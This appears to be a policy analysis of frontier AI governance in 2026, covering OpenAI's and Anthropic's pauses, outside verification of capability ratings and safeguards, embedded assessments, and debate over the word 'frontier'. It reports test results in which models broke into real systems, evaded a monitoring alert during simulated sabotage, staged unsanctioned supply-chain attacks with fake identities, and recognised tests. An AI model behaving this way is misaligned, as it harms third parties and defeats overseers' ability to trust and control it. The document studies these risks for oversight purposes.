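Under the strict reading of the halt, OpenAI promised to stop all work on Astra until it had revised its framework. It broke that promise, because some Astra training and testing continued throughout August and it released the model without a revised framework.

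On the lenient reading, internal standards for Critical models were enough, so whether OpenAI had done enough depends on when it finished them. OpenAI announced its stricter controls on August 7, but on August 18 it was still keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It continued smaller-scale training under the controls it already had, and restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

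If the standards were complete only on August 28, even the lenient reading required OpenAI to halt all Astra development for three weeks, and OpenAI halted only part of it. If OpenAI could set a separate standard for each kind of work, it kept its promise, because it held back the large run until that run had its own standard. The framework's wording doesn't settle whether separate standards were allowed. A partial halt serves the rule's purpose, which is to stop a company from doing dangerous work before it knows how to do it safely, but it also lets the company decide which work is dangerous.

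OpenAI could also argue that it never owed a halt, but its handling of earlier models weakens that defence. The halt applies once a model "reaches" the Critical threshold, and the company did not conclude that this had happened until September 1, when the new requirements were in place. With earlier models, however, OpenAI had applied its High safeguards as soon as it could not rule out High capability. Waiting for certainty makes even less sense for a Critical model, which may keep getting more capable while the testers gather evidence.

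OpenAI did not revise the framework before releasing its first Critical model, although it had said on August 18 that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its September 1 announcement of the Critical rating still linked to the April 2025 version, and the system card published two days later used the same definition of Critical. OpenAI's November statement on its safeguards described its practices but did not update the framework.

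### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on making models more capable.

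Amodei wrote that the delay was not due to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. The events of the summer may still have influenced the decision. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios.

Anthropic's position also changed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI described its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. By then both companies were using the word "pacing", and the leading developers had jointly signed a public letter on the subject. Three months later, Anthropic announced a delay longer than OpenAI's two-week training pause.

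The thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are very unlikely to have triggered the delay directly, because they describe what a model can do, and nobody can test a model before its training has started. Anthropic could have predicted from its existing models that the next one would cross a threshold, but Amodei mentions no such forecast or rating in his explanation of the delay. He presents the higher standard as one the company had recently decided to adopt.

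Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy might have required a delay. The company had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy. *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a critical commentary, describes the remaining commitment as a pause that depends on Anthropic's leadership judging both that the company is leading the race and that the danger is material.

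Whether the condition about leading the race was met would have been debatable by late November, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on Epoch's index. Amodei did not rely on that condition to explain the delay.

The delay also fits poorly with Anthropic's reason for dropping the old promise. In February the company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, this could result in "a world that is less safe", as PC Gamer reported. Amodei later called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may have thought that competitors would follow, or that Anthropic would keep its position despite the delay. Either way, he accepted the kind of delay that Anthropic had rewritten its policy to avoid imposing automatically.

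Voluntary action had the advantage that Anthropic could postpone training before any test showed a dangerous capability, whereas a rule based on test results could not have applied until there was a model to test. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the measures in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* under the heading "Anthropic Takes Voluntary Action", although he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate.

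The drawback is that the people who chose the delay can also end it whenever they like. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, made this criticism of the pauses in the summer, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic's delay is open to the same objection. Amodei gave a month for the restart, but outsiders cannot learn from the announcement how good the security and alignment have to be by then.

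### Which decisions the ratings changed

The clearest evidence that a rating mattered comes from two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released on September 22, less than three weeks after Astra. OpenAI said it treated both as High in cybersecurity and gave them the safeguards it had used for their GPT-5.6 predecessors. All three GPT-6 models came out in the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, so general alarm about it cannot explain why Astra got stronger protections. OpenAI might have protected its most capable model more heavily even without a formal rating, but the difference in protections matched the difference in ratings, with Astra at Critical and the other two at High.

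The ratings also changed how OpenAI handled its models. In February, OpenAI introduced identity checks for people who often used the model for high-risk cyber work because of its High rating. In August, the possibility of a Critical rating led OpenAI to monitor all of Astra's tool use and stop work that did not meet its new controls. OpenAI introduced both measures within a day of its assessment, which is evidence that the assessment prompted them.

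A Critical rating has so far affected when and to whom OpenAI releases a model's most dangerous abilities, but the ratings did not decide whether it would release a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with a High rating. By August 10, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had reported that OpenAI would eventually release Astra, although the company did not settle the model's rating or finish its safeguards until three weeks later. In November, OpenAI released two more models rated Critical for cybersecurity. No published case shows a Critical rating keeping a model off the market.

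The July break-in caused the two-week training pause, and Anthropic's leadership chose the November delay. The hold on OpenAI's largest training run had more than one cause. OpenAI attributed its stricter approach to the incident and the early evidence about Astra, and said rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent. Because the incident and the evidence came within weeks of each other, outsiders can't tell whether either alone would have stopped the run.

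## Whether outsiders can check the label and the rating

Nearly everything the public knows about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. An outsider checking a developer's account would have to test separate claims about a model's training compute, rank, capability rating and safeguards.

### Training compute

When a developer publishes its hardware and training time, the main unknown is how close its chips ran to their top speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of iGPT-L, a version of the early image model ImageGPT, which took about 2,500 chip-days to train. The total was 8.1 × 10^21 operations if the chips averaged 30% of their top speed, and 1.35 × 10^22 if they averaged 50%, the top of the usual range. A wrong guess about this percentage therefore changes the estimate by less than a factor of two.

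The leading companies often publish much less. In that case, Epoch collects models whose compute and benchmark scores it knows, and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark showing how scores rise with compute. It then uses the curves in reverse to estimate how much compute would normally produce the new model's scores. Epoch combines many benchmarks and adds anything it knows about the developer's chips.

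This method assumes the developer used its compute about as efficiently as others did. The small model described earlier took 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train, while the large model it was distilled from took 9.6 × 10^25. If the small model scored almost as well as the large one, Epoch's estimate could be nearly 20 times too high.

Epoch gives each estimate one of three confidence labels, based on 90% confidence intervals. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is labeled "speculative" because Epoch had to rely on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

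These errors are large compared with the gap between the legal thresholds. Suppose Epoch correctly estimates Heron's compute at 3 × 10^25 operations but labels the figure "likely". The interval then runs from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26, which includes both the European and American thresholds. An estimate labeled "speculative" would have to exceed 3.1 × 10^27 for its whole interval to be above the American threshold.

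Epoch also records fine-tuning compute separately, whereas California's total includes it. The difference used to be small. According to an article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on later stages that can also use significant compute.

Training logs and records of chip use would settle the question, and a developer could show them to an auditor without publishing them.

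### Rank on benchmarks

A model's rank among released models is the easiest claim to check. Anyone can pay for access to a model and run a public benchmark on it, as Epoch and Artificial Analysis do.

But companies also have models they haven't released. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", which leaves open whether the company had a stronger one. An unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in in July. Customers could not test Astra until four weeks after OpenAI concluded that it might have Critical cyber capabilities.

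The public frontier therefore lags the real one by an amount outsiders can't measure. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is how far it trails the best closed models on sale, and it may trail the best models in existence by more. Epoch AI likewise counts only publicly announced models when it projects how many will exceed a compute threshold.

Outsiders can apply the Frontier Model Forum's definition with public data because it compares a model only with widely deployed ones. The Seoul definition refers to "the most advanced models". If that includes unreleased models, only the companies could apply it, and each would know only about its own unreleased models.

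For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, in which the companies approved any non-public information. This is better evidence than public benchmarks can provide, but it covers only early 2026. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

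### Capability ratings

An outsider can more easily show that a rating is too low than that it is right. If a customer gets a model rated below High to carry out a whole attack on a well-defended network, the rating is wrong. A failed attempt doesn't show that the rating is right, because better tools or more attempts might have succeeded.

Repeating the developer's tests would help outsiders check the rating, but many of the tests are private. OpenAI's debugging test consists of bugs from its own research. When Astra broke into a browser and an operating system, OpenAI withheld the products' names and the details of the attacks, because other people's computers might still have had the same flaws. It also hasn't published its detailed biological scenarios, though it has shown them to some trusted third parties.

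Secrecy can make a test more accurate as well as safer. OpenAI's reverse-engineering test uses 19 privately developed programs, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. ExploitBench used public flaws, which a model may have seen. But readers have to trust OpenAI's score on a private test unless OpenAI lets someone else run the test.

Outsiders also usually test a different version of the model. OpenAI measures capability on versions that rarely refuse, while a customer's version may refuse most of the dangerous tasks. So a researcher with an ordinary Astra account could easily conclude that OpenAI had rated the model far too high.

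Models increasingly recognise that they are being tested, which is a further difficulty for both internal and external testers. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, found signs of this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or perform below its ability. Testers who can read the model's raw reasoning have a better chance of noticing this, although Astra's reasoning is a less reliable guide than Sol's was.

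An outsider who had all the test results would still lack the Capabilities Report and the Safety Advisory Group's reasons, and the rating depends on those too.

### Safeguards

Anyone can show that a safeguard can fail by finding a jailbreak, but confirming that the safeguards are good enough is much harder. The 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's account of Astra comes from the company's own set of jailbreaks. In its broader jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. This is good practice, but outsiders cannot check how varied or difficult the prompts were.

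Monitoring is even harder for outsiders to observe. OpenAI tested its internal monitoring by telling Astra to carry out sabotage in a simulated copy of company systems. Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert, which immediately calls the security team. The public knows about this weakness only because OpenAI reported it.

Even the full Safeguards Report wouldn't let an outsider confirm that the safeguards are good enough, because OpenAI has not said how much risk is acceptable. The outsider could only judge whether the company's evidence supports its estimate of the risk.

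| Claim | What would confirm it | What outsiders can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Training logs and records of chip use | Estimate it, with errors of up to 3, 10 or 31 times in either direction |
| Rank on benchmarks | Scores for all leading models, including unreleased ones | Rank the released models |
| Capability rating | The private tests, a version that doesn't refuse, its raw reasoning, and the reviewers' reasons | Show that a rating is too low by getting the model to do more |
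| Adequate safeguards | The full Safeguards Report, monitoring records, and a stated level of acceptable risk | Find ways past the safeguards |

### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

Some outsiders get more access than the public does. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of its models before release. It describes these tests as supplementing its own preparedness evaluations, so they can influence a rating but don't determine it.

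Irregular's tests of Astra gave mixed support to the Critical rating. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown flaws affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases, but solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI published these results in its system card, including the ones that made a Critical rating look less certain.

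The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, also tested Astra before its release. It wanted to know whether the model would attack outside targets when asked only to complete a cybersecurity test, as OpenAI's models had done in July. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that other AI models simulated the whole environment, so Astra could not harm any real system. The institute turned off the filters that normally block such activity to see what Astra would attempt without them.

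GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations (Constantin, 2026), more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. This rate doesn't predict how often Astra would attack real projects, because the institute chose the scenarios and removed a layer of protection.

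These results are still important because OpenAI's main conclusion suggested the opposite. OpenAI wrote that Astra was better aligned than Sol, and in its own test based on the July incident, only Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems. Both sets of results can be correct, since the scenarios differed, but somebody who saw only OpenAI's test would have thought this particular problem was solved. OpenAI's system card has sections on the institute's work, and the institute published its own report 25 days after the release.

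Later government tests gave the Critical rating more support. In December, UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Specialists had reviewed its security design, and the institute had not deliberately planted any route into it. Both Astra models solved it with their cyber safeguards disabled. This result is closer to what the Critical threshold describes than scores on OpenAI's Cyber Range, which is less well defended. It came three months after customers first got access to GPT-6 Astra.

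### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Most outside testers use a model through an external interface before its release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that they can therefore miss risks that depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and staff. The paper recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

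Sam Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Ten days later, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often allow such a delay, but it also lets a company release a model before customers learn what the assessors found.

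OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's first four assessors on November 16. The largest project with published terms is Apollo Research's, which has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

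For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected released and unreleased models, training data, records of suspicious behaviour and conversations with researchers. Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

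METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests missed. METR can sample versions of the model from different points in the run, read training and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within the run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and read their raw reasoning. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI can also request redactions, though Transluce can say publicly if the redactions affected its conclusions. The full findings go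 to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will instead produce findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. It also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is less useful as an independent check.

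Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, and Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

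That rule could discourage the employees with the most to say. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

The assessments also don't cover the capability ratings. OpenAI chose to begin with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, which are reasonable priorities after the Hugging Face break-in. But the public won't learn from any of the four projects whether GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating in self-improvement is correct, or whether the model should have been rated Critical in biology.

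### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025, Anthropic has allowed METR to review its arguments about risk. One Anthropic report argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts of that report, so METR could see what the public version left out.

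METR (2026) did a similar review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It assessed an unredacted version of Anthropic's February report and then a revised version from March. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, so readers could see how its opinion changed.

In May, METR publicly rejected Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR kept that sentence in an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

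METR's finding shows that an outside reviewer with access to non-public material can disagree with a developer and publish the disagreement. It doesn't show that the risk was high, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. METR had no power to make Anthropic act on the finding, and Opus 4.6 was already on the market.

These reviews aren't automatic either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but it had not requested one for the August 2026 report when Mowshowitz discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

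### Checks required by law

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised and kept the required records. But if the company's framework leaves a rating to the company's judgement, the company can follow the framework and still get the rating wrong. The audit would also largely exclude OpenAI's stricter voluntary promises, because OpenAI uses a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties.

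European regulators can examine the models directly. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, request access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

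With these powers, the Commission could settle the question of training compute without Epoch's curves, because the Act requires providers to document that compute for the regulator. It could also require that an evaluation include a version of the model with fewer refusals, if it considers that necessary to assess a systemic risk. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so the Commission's authority is less clear for models used only internally. The Commission also can't publish everything it sees, because the Act protects trade secrets.

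### Levels of assurance

"Independently tested" could mean that outsiders spent a weekend testing a public chatbot or months testing inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much an audit can establish.

At AAL-1, described as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust, and assess the company as a whole. The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything important.

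OpenAI's embedded assessments give assessors some of the access that AAL-2 calls for, but each covers a narrow subject. METR's work on the four companies' internal models came closer to assessing whole companies, but it also depended on what the companies provided. None of the existing checks would reliably catch a developer that falsified its records or hid its best model.

The paper also recommends that audit findings include the conditions under which they hold and expire when those conditions change. For example, an audit of Heron from before it got a better debugger should no longer be valid once Heron's score has risen from 48 to 63.

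One objection to outside audits is the staff time they require. Apollo's pilot takes 24 person-months, equivalent to six people for four months, to examine one set of questions at one company. Keeping six people at each of five developers year-round would take 30 full-time specialists, and they would not have assessed any biological or cyber ratings. Audits can also be too slow. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra in less than eleven weeks, so a four-month assessment that began on its release day would have finished after its successor came out. Brundage and colleagues suggest reserving detailed reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance. For the rest, they suggest automated monitoring and reviews after major releases or incidents.

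Companies also have good reasons for secrecy. A leak from an auditor's laptop could expose model weights, unpatched software flaws or training methods. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditors and penetration testers already handle sensitive information under strict agreements, and that auditors can read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. These measures help protect the company, but readers of a redacted report have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the auditor is independent.

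Transluce has accepted no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing, provides the devices and workspace, and approves the staff. OpenAI also decides whether to grant further access, and Transluce hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027. This could weaken Transluce's independence, because an assessor that relies on a developer for access has a reason to avoid offending it, even if it isn't paid.

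Brundage and colleagues want companies to disclose financial relationships. They also want standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The paper has a potential conflict of interest, since its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became standard. Their expertise is a good reason to take the proposal seriously, but letting these organisations write their own accreditation rules would be unwise.

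## The argument that "frontier" is a marketing label

Some critics regard "frontier" as a marketing term because outsiders can check so little of what developers claim. They argue that developers decide which models are frontier models, that they use the word selectively, to gain prestige without taking on duties, and that no outside test constrains them. If all three points are true, the word works as marketing, however a company defines it.

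### How well the premises hold up

Developers often decide for themselves whether to call a model "frontier." OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and deleted the sentence within hours, and nobody outside the company had a say in either decision. But the three state laws use the number of training operations to determine whether a model qualifies, and President Trump's order gives that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

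The companies didn't invent the term either. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) traces "frontier AI" back to 2018, when several Chinese news reports used it for advanced research in general. Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist who took part in the Bletchley summit, wrote shortly before it that OpenAI had coined the term, and complained that the British government had let the AI industry set the agenda. His claim is stronger for the term's newer link with danger, because OpenAI employees helped write the 2023 paper in which Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models by their possible dangers.

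GPT-4.1 is the best evidence for the premise about prestige and duties. OpenAI advertised its gains in programming, then said it wasn't a frontier model when asked about the missing system card. GPT-4.5 is evidence against the premise, because OpenAI declined the label for its largest model on launch day, when praise would have been most useful, and published the test results anyway. Two cases are too few to establish a habit, and a fair test would compare what the leading developers called each model in launch material and in safety documents, for every release over several years.

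The claim that no outside test constrains developers is too strong, because anyone could run public benchmarks on a mediocre model labelled "frontier" and show that dozens of others were better. A developer's denial that its model is "frontier" is harder to refute, because benchmarks can't settle whether a strong model qualifies under a safety framework that never defines the word. The sceptics therefore have better evidence that developers can avoid duties by withholding the label than that they can use it as empty marketing.

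The argument that "frontier" is a marketing label also assumes that the word changes what people believe or do. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* supports this in general terms. It argues that definitions and metaphors can affect policy and how well laws work, and that the term "frontier AI models" was central to the Bletchley summit. Several critics have tried to show what effect "frontier" in particular has.

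### Helfrich and the charge of distraction

Gina Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, calls on readers to reject the term "frontier AI". *A Frugal AI Framework for India* summarises her argument under the heading of hype. On this account, frontier AI is hypothetical, and talking about it draws attention away from the harm AI already does and towards "existential risk", the possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

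The danger of hacking, at least, is no longer "hypothetical", since OpenAI's models broke into a real company in July 2026. A break-in is still much less serious than human extinction. But the charge of distraction doesn't depend on whether the danger is hypothetical, because a real danger can also draw attention away from other problems.

Others have made the same charge. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics, argued in 2023 that looking for risks that may never exist distracts from inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, courts and job interviews. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who thinks AI companies' warnings hide environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* gives the example of an algorithm dictating a warehouse worker's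 movements while governments convene "frontier-AI taskforces".

The British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, explaining that the new name reflected its focus. The change shows that officials thought the word "frontier" mattered. But the government had announced the money before it changed the name, so the word can't have attracted the funding. To prove that work on frontier models distracted officials from present harms, critics would have to show that it led them to drop or delay work on those harms.

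Lawmakers can regulate frontier models and also address harms that don't require one. Mike Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, supports frontier regulation but warns that it isn't enough. He cites the Take It Down Act, a federal law against sharing intimate images without consent, as an example of a rule for such harms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends looking ahead as long as writers keep to futures they can understand reasonably well from present knowledge. That standard would support preparing for better hacking tools more readily than preparing for human extinction.

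The critics make a stronger case about what the definitions leave out. OpenAI's framework covers only the most severe harms, so a company could meet every requirement in it and still mistreat the workers who label its training data.

### The metaphor and its glamour

*How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, objects to the metaphor itself. Americans used the idea of open land in the West to justify conquest, and the essay argues that the same idea now serves as a "permission structure" for AI companies. Gold miners in the 1840s trespassed on public land and then staked private claims to what they found. The essay likens this to developers training models on copyrighted work and hoping the courts won't catch up.

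The comparison describes the companies' behaviour better than it explains it. According to the essay itself, Uber and Airbnb ignored or evaded local laws on taxis and hotels, and neither needed to call its product "frontier" to do so. People with very different aims have also used the metaphor, including the founders of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online.

The geographer Stephanie Wakefield (2026), in *Frontier Panic*, makes nearly the opposite complaint. She likes the word's old associations with risk and experiment, and regrets that AI safety researchers have turned a technical comparison into a name for something dangerous that only experts may handle. If Schneier and Sanders hear an invitation to break rules and Wakefield hears a demand for more of them, the word can't affect every audience in the same way.

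A company may still benefit from having both meanings available. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, coin the term "glosslighting" for using a technical word that suggests a familiar, more impressive meaning, while keeping the option of retreating to the technical one. "Agent" is one of their examples. A customer may imagine something that deliberates and takes initiative, but the developer, when challenged, can describe a program that generates text, calls a tool and repeats. The term applies even without an intention to deceive, if the misunderstanding is foreseeable and the speaker's institution benefits from it.

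"Frontier" fits this account only partly. Its everyday meaning, at the forefront of research or technology, is close to the technical definition by rank. The more important difference is between being among the best and being dangerous. Making Science Public compares the word to the drawing in which some viewers see a duck and others a rabbit. An investor can take it to mean that a company's models lead the world, and a minister can take it to mean that they are too dangerous to regulate without the company's advice.

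### Whether the word favours large firms

That advice worries another group of critics. Noema argues that warnings of catastrophe make the companies "indispensable intermediaries" between civilisation and what might destroy it, a role that requires huge investment and little regulation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also thinks that executives' talk of danger keeps regulators from intervening. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points to a September 2023 speech in which European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and then praised voluntary rules designed by American companies.

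These critics address claims of extreme danger more than the word "frontier", and events since 2023 weaken part of their case. Three American states and the European Union now have binding rules, and the state laws place their main duties on companies with large revenues, which makes those laws poorly suited to keeping small rivals out.

Large firms may benefit more from the assumption behind such laws that only a handful of developers matter. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that if millions of people could build frontier models, governments might have to focus more on regulating their use. As long as the assumption holds, officials have good reason to spend most of their time with a few companies, and those companies get the most chances to influence the rules.

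### What a vague word can do

Defenders of the term reply that it names a real group of models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* calls "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given time, but warns that governance shouldn't cover only those models. Sexton stresses that the abilities of these models are unpredictable and that each generation raises new questions. Wherever the exact boundary lies, regulators have good reason to look first at the newest and strongest models if they want to know what AI will soon be able to do.

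Sexton's memo also shows how people apply the word without a formula. In May 2026 he listed seven frontier models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, without giving a cut-off. He included Mistral even though, by published estimates, it had not trained a model with 10^26 operations. Another analyst might have left Mistral out, but few would have removed OpenAI or added an unknown company.

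"Tall" has a similarly unclear boundary. If a man of 1.95 metres is tall, then so is a man one millimetre shorter, but repeating that step often enough would make everybody tall. People still use the word without trouble because they mostly apply it to clear cases. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 is clearly a frontier model by rank and a chatbot from 2023 clearly isn't, even if Amazon's Ergo is a doubtful case.

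Both words also depend on a comparison, and might mislead when it is left out. A man who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player. OpenAI had compared GPT-4.5 only with its own models, which explains the confusion over the model better than vagueness does.

The comparison with "tall" doesn't fully excuse the vagueness of "frontier". "Tall" has one meaning with an imprecise boundary, whereas "frontier" can refer to rank, compute or danger, and readers still wouldn't know which one a speaker meant if each had a precise boundary. Much more also depends on whether a model is called "frontier" than on whether a person is called tall. When height does matter, as on a roller coaster, the operator sets a minimum and has an employee check each child against it. The state laws set a similar threshold for models, although developers still do most of the measuring. OpenAI's Preparedness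 Framework sets no such threshold, and the company does its own measuring.

### GPT-2 and the first warning

Suspicion of marketing is strongest when a company announces that its own model is dangerous. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and declined to release it because of "concerns about malicious applications". The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam among the possible misuses. It also claims record scores on several benchmarks and ends by inviting people excited about such models to apply for jobs.

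There was little evidence that the model was dangerous. OpenAI published hand-picked samples and wrote that even on familiar topics, only about half of the model's attempts were reasonable. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same model.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. The first public version was 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review, and larger ones followed in May and August. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. *How to Share Dangerous AI* notes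 that OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions already available. OpenAI released the full model in November.

The Cornell result suggests that the concern had some basis. But withholding the model achieved little when so many others could build a similar one. The engineer Chip Huyen took this view at the time, while allowing that the precedent might be useful for later projects.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the second

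On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

This time the developer presented much more evidence. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Anthropic reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, on a line of code that an automated testing tool had reached five million times without detecting it. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

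In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport was skeptical of Anthropic's claims about Mythos. He noted that Anthropic had said almost the same about Opus 4.6, with "over 500" vulnerabilities instead of "thousands", and that outsiders couldn't judge a private model. He is right that finding vulnerabilities was not a new ability. But the Firefox results concern exploiting them, and that ability improved greatly if Anthropic's figures are accurate.

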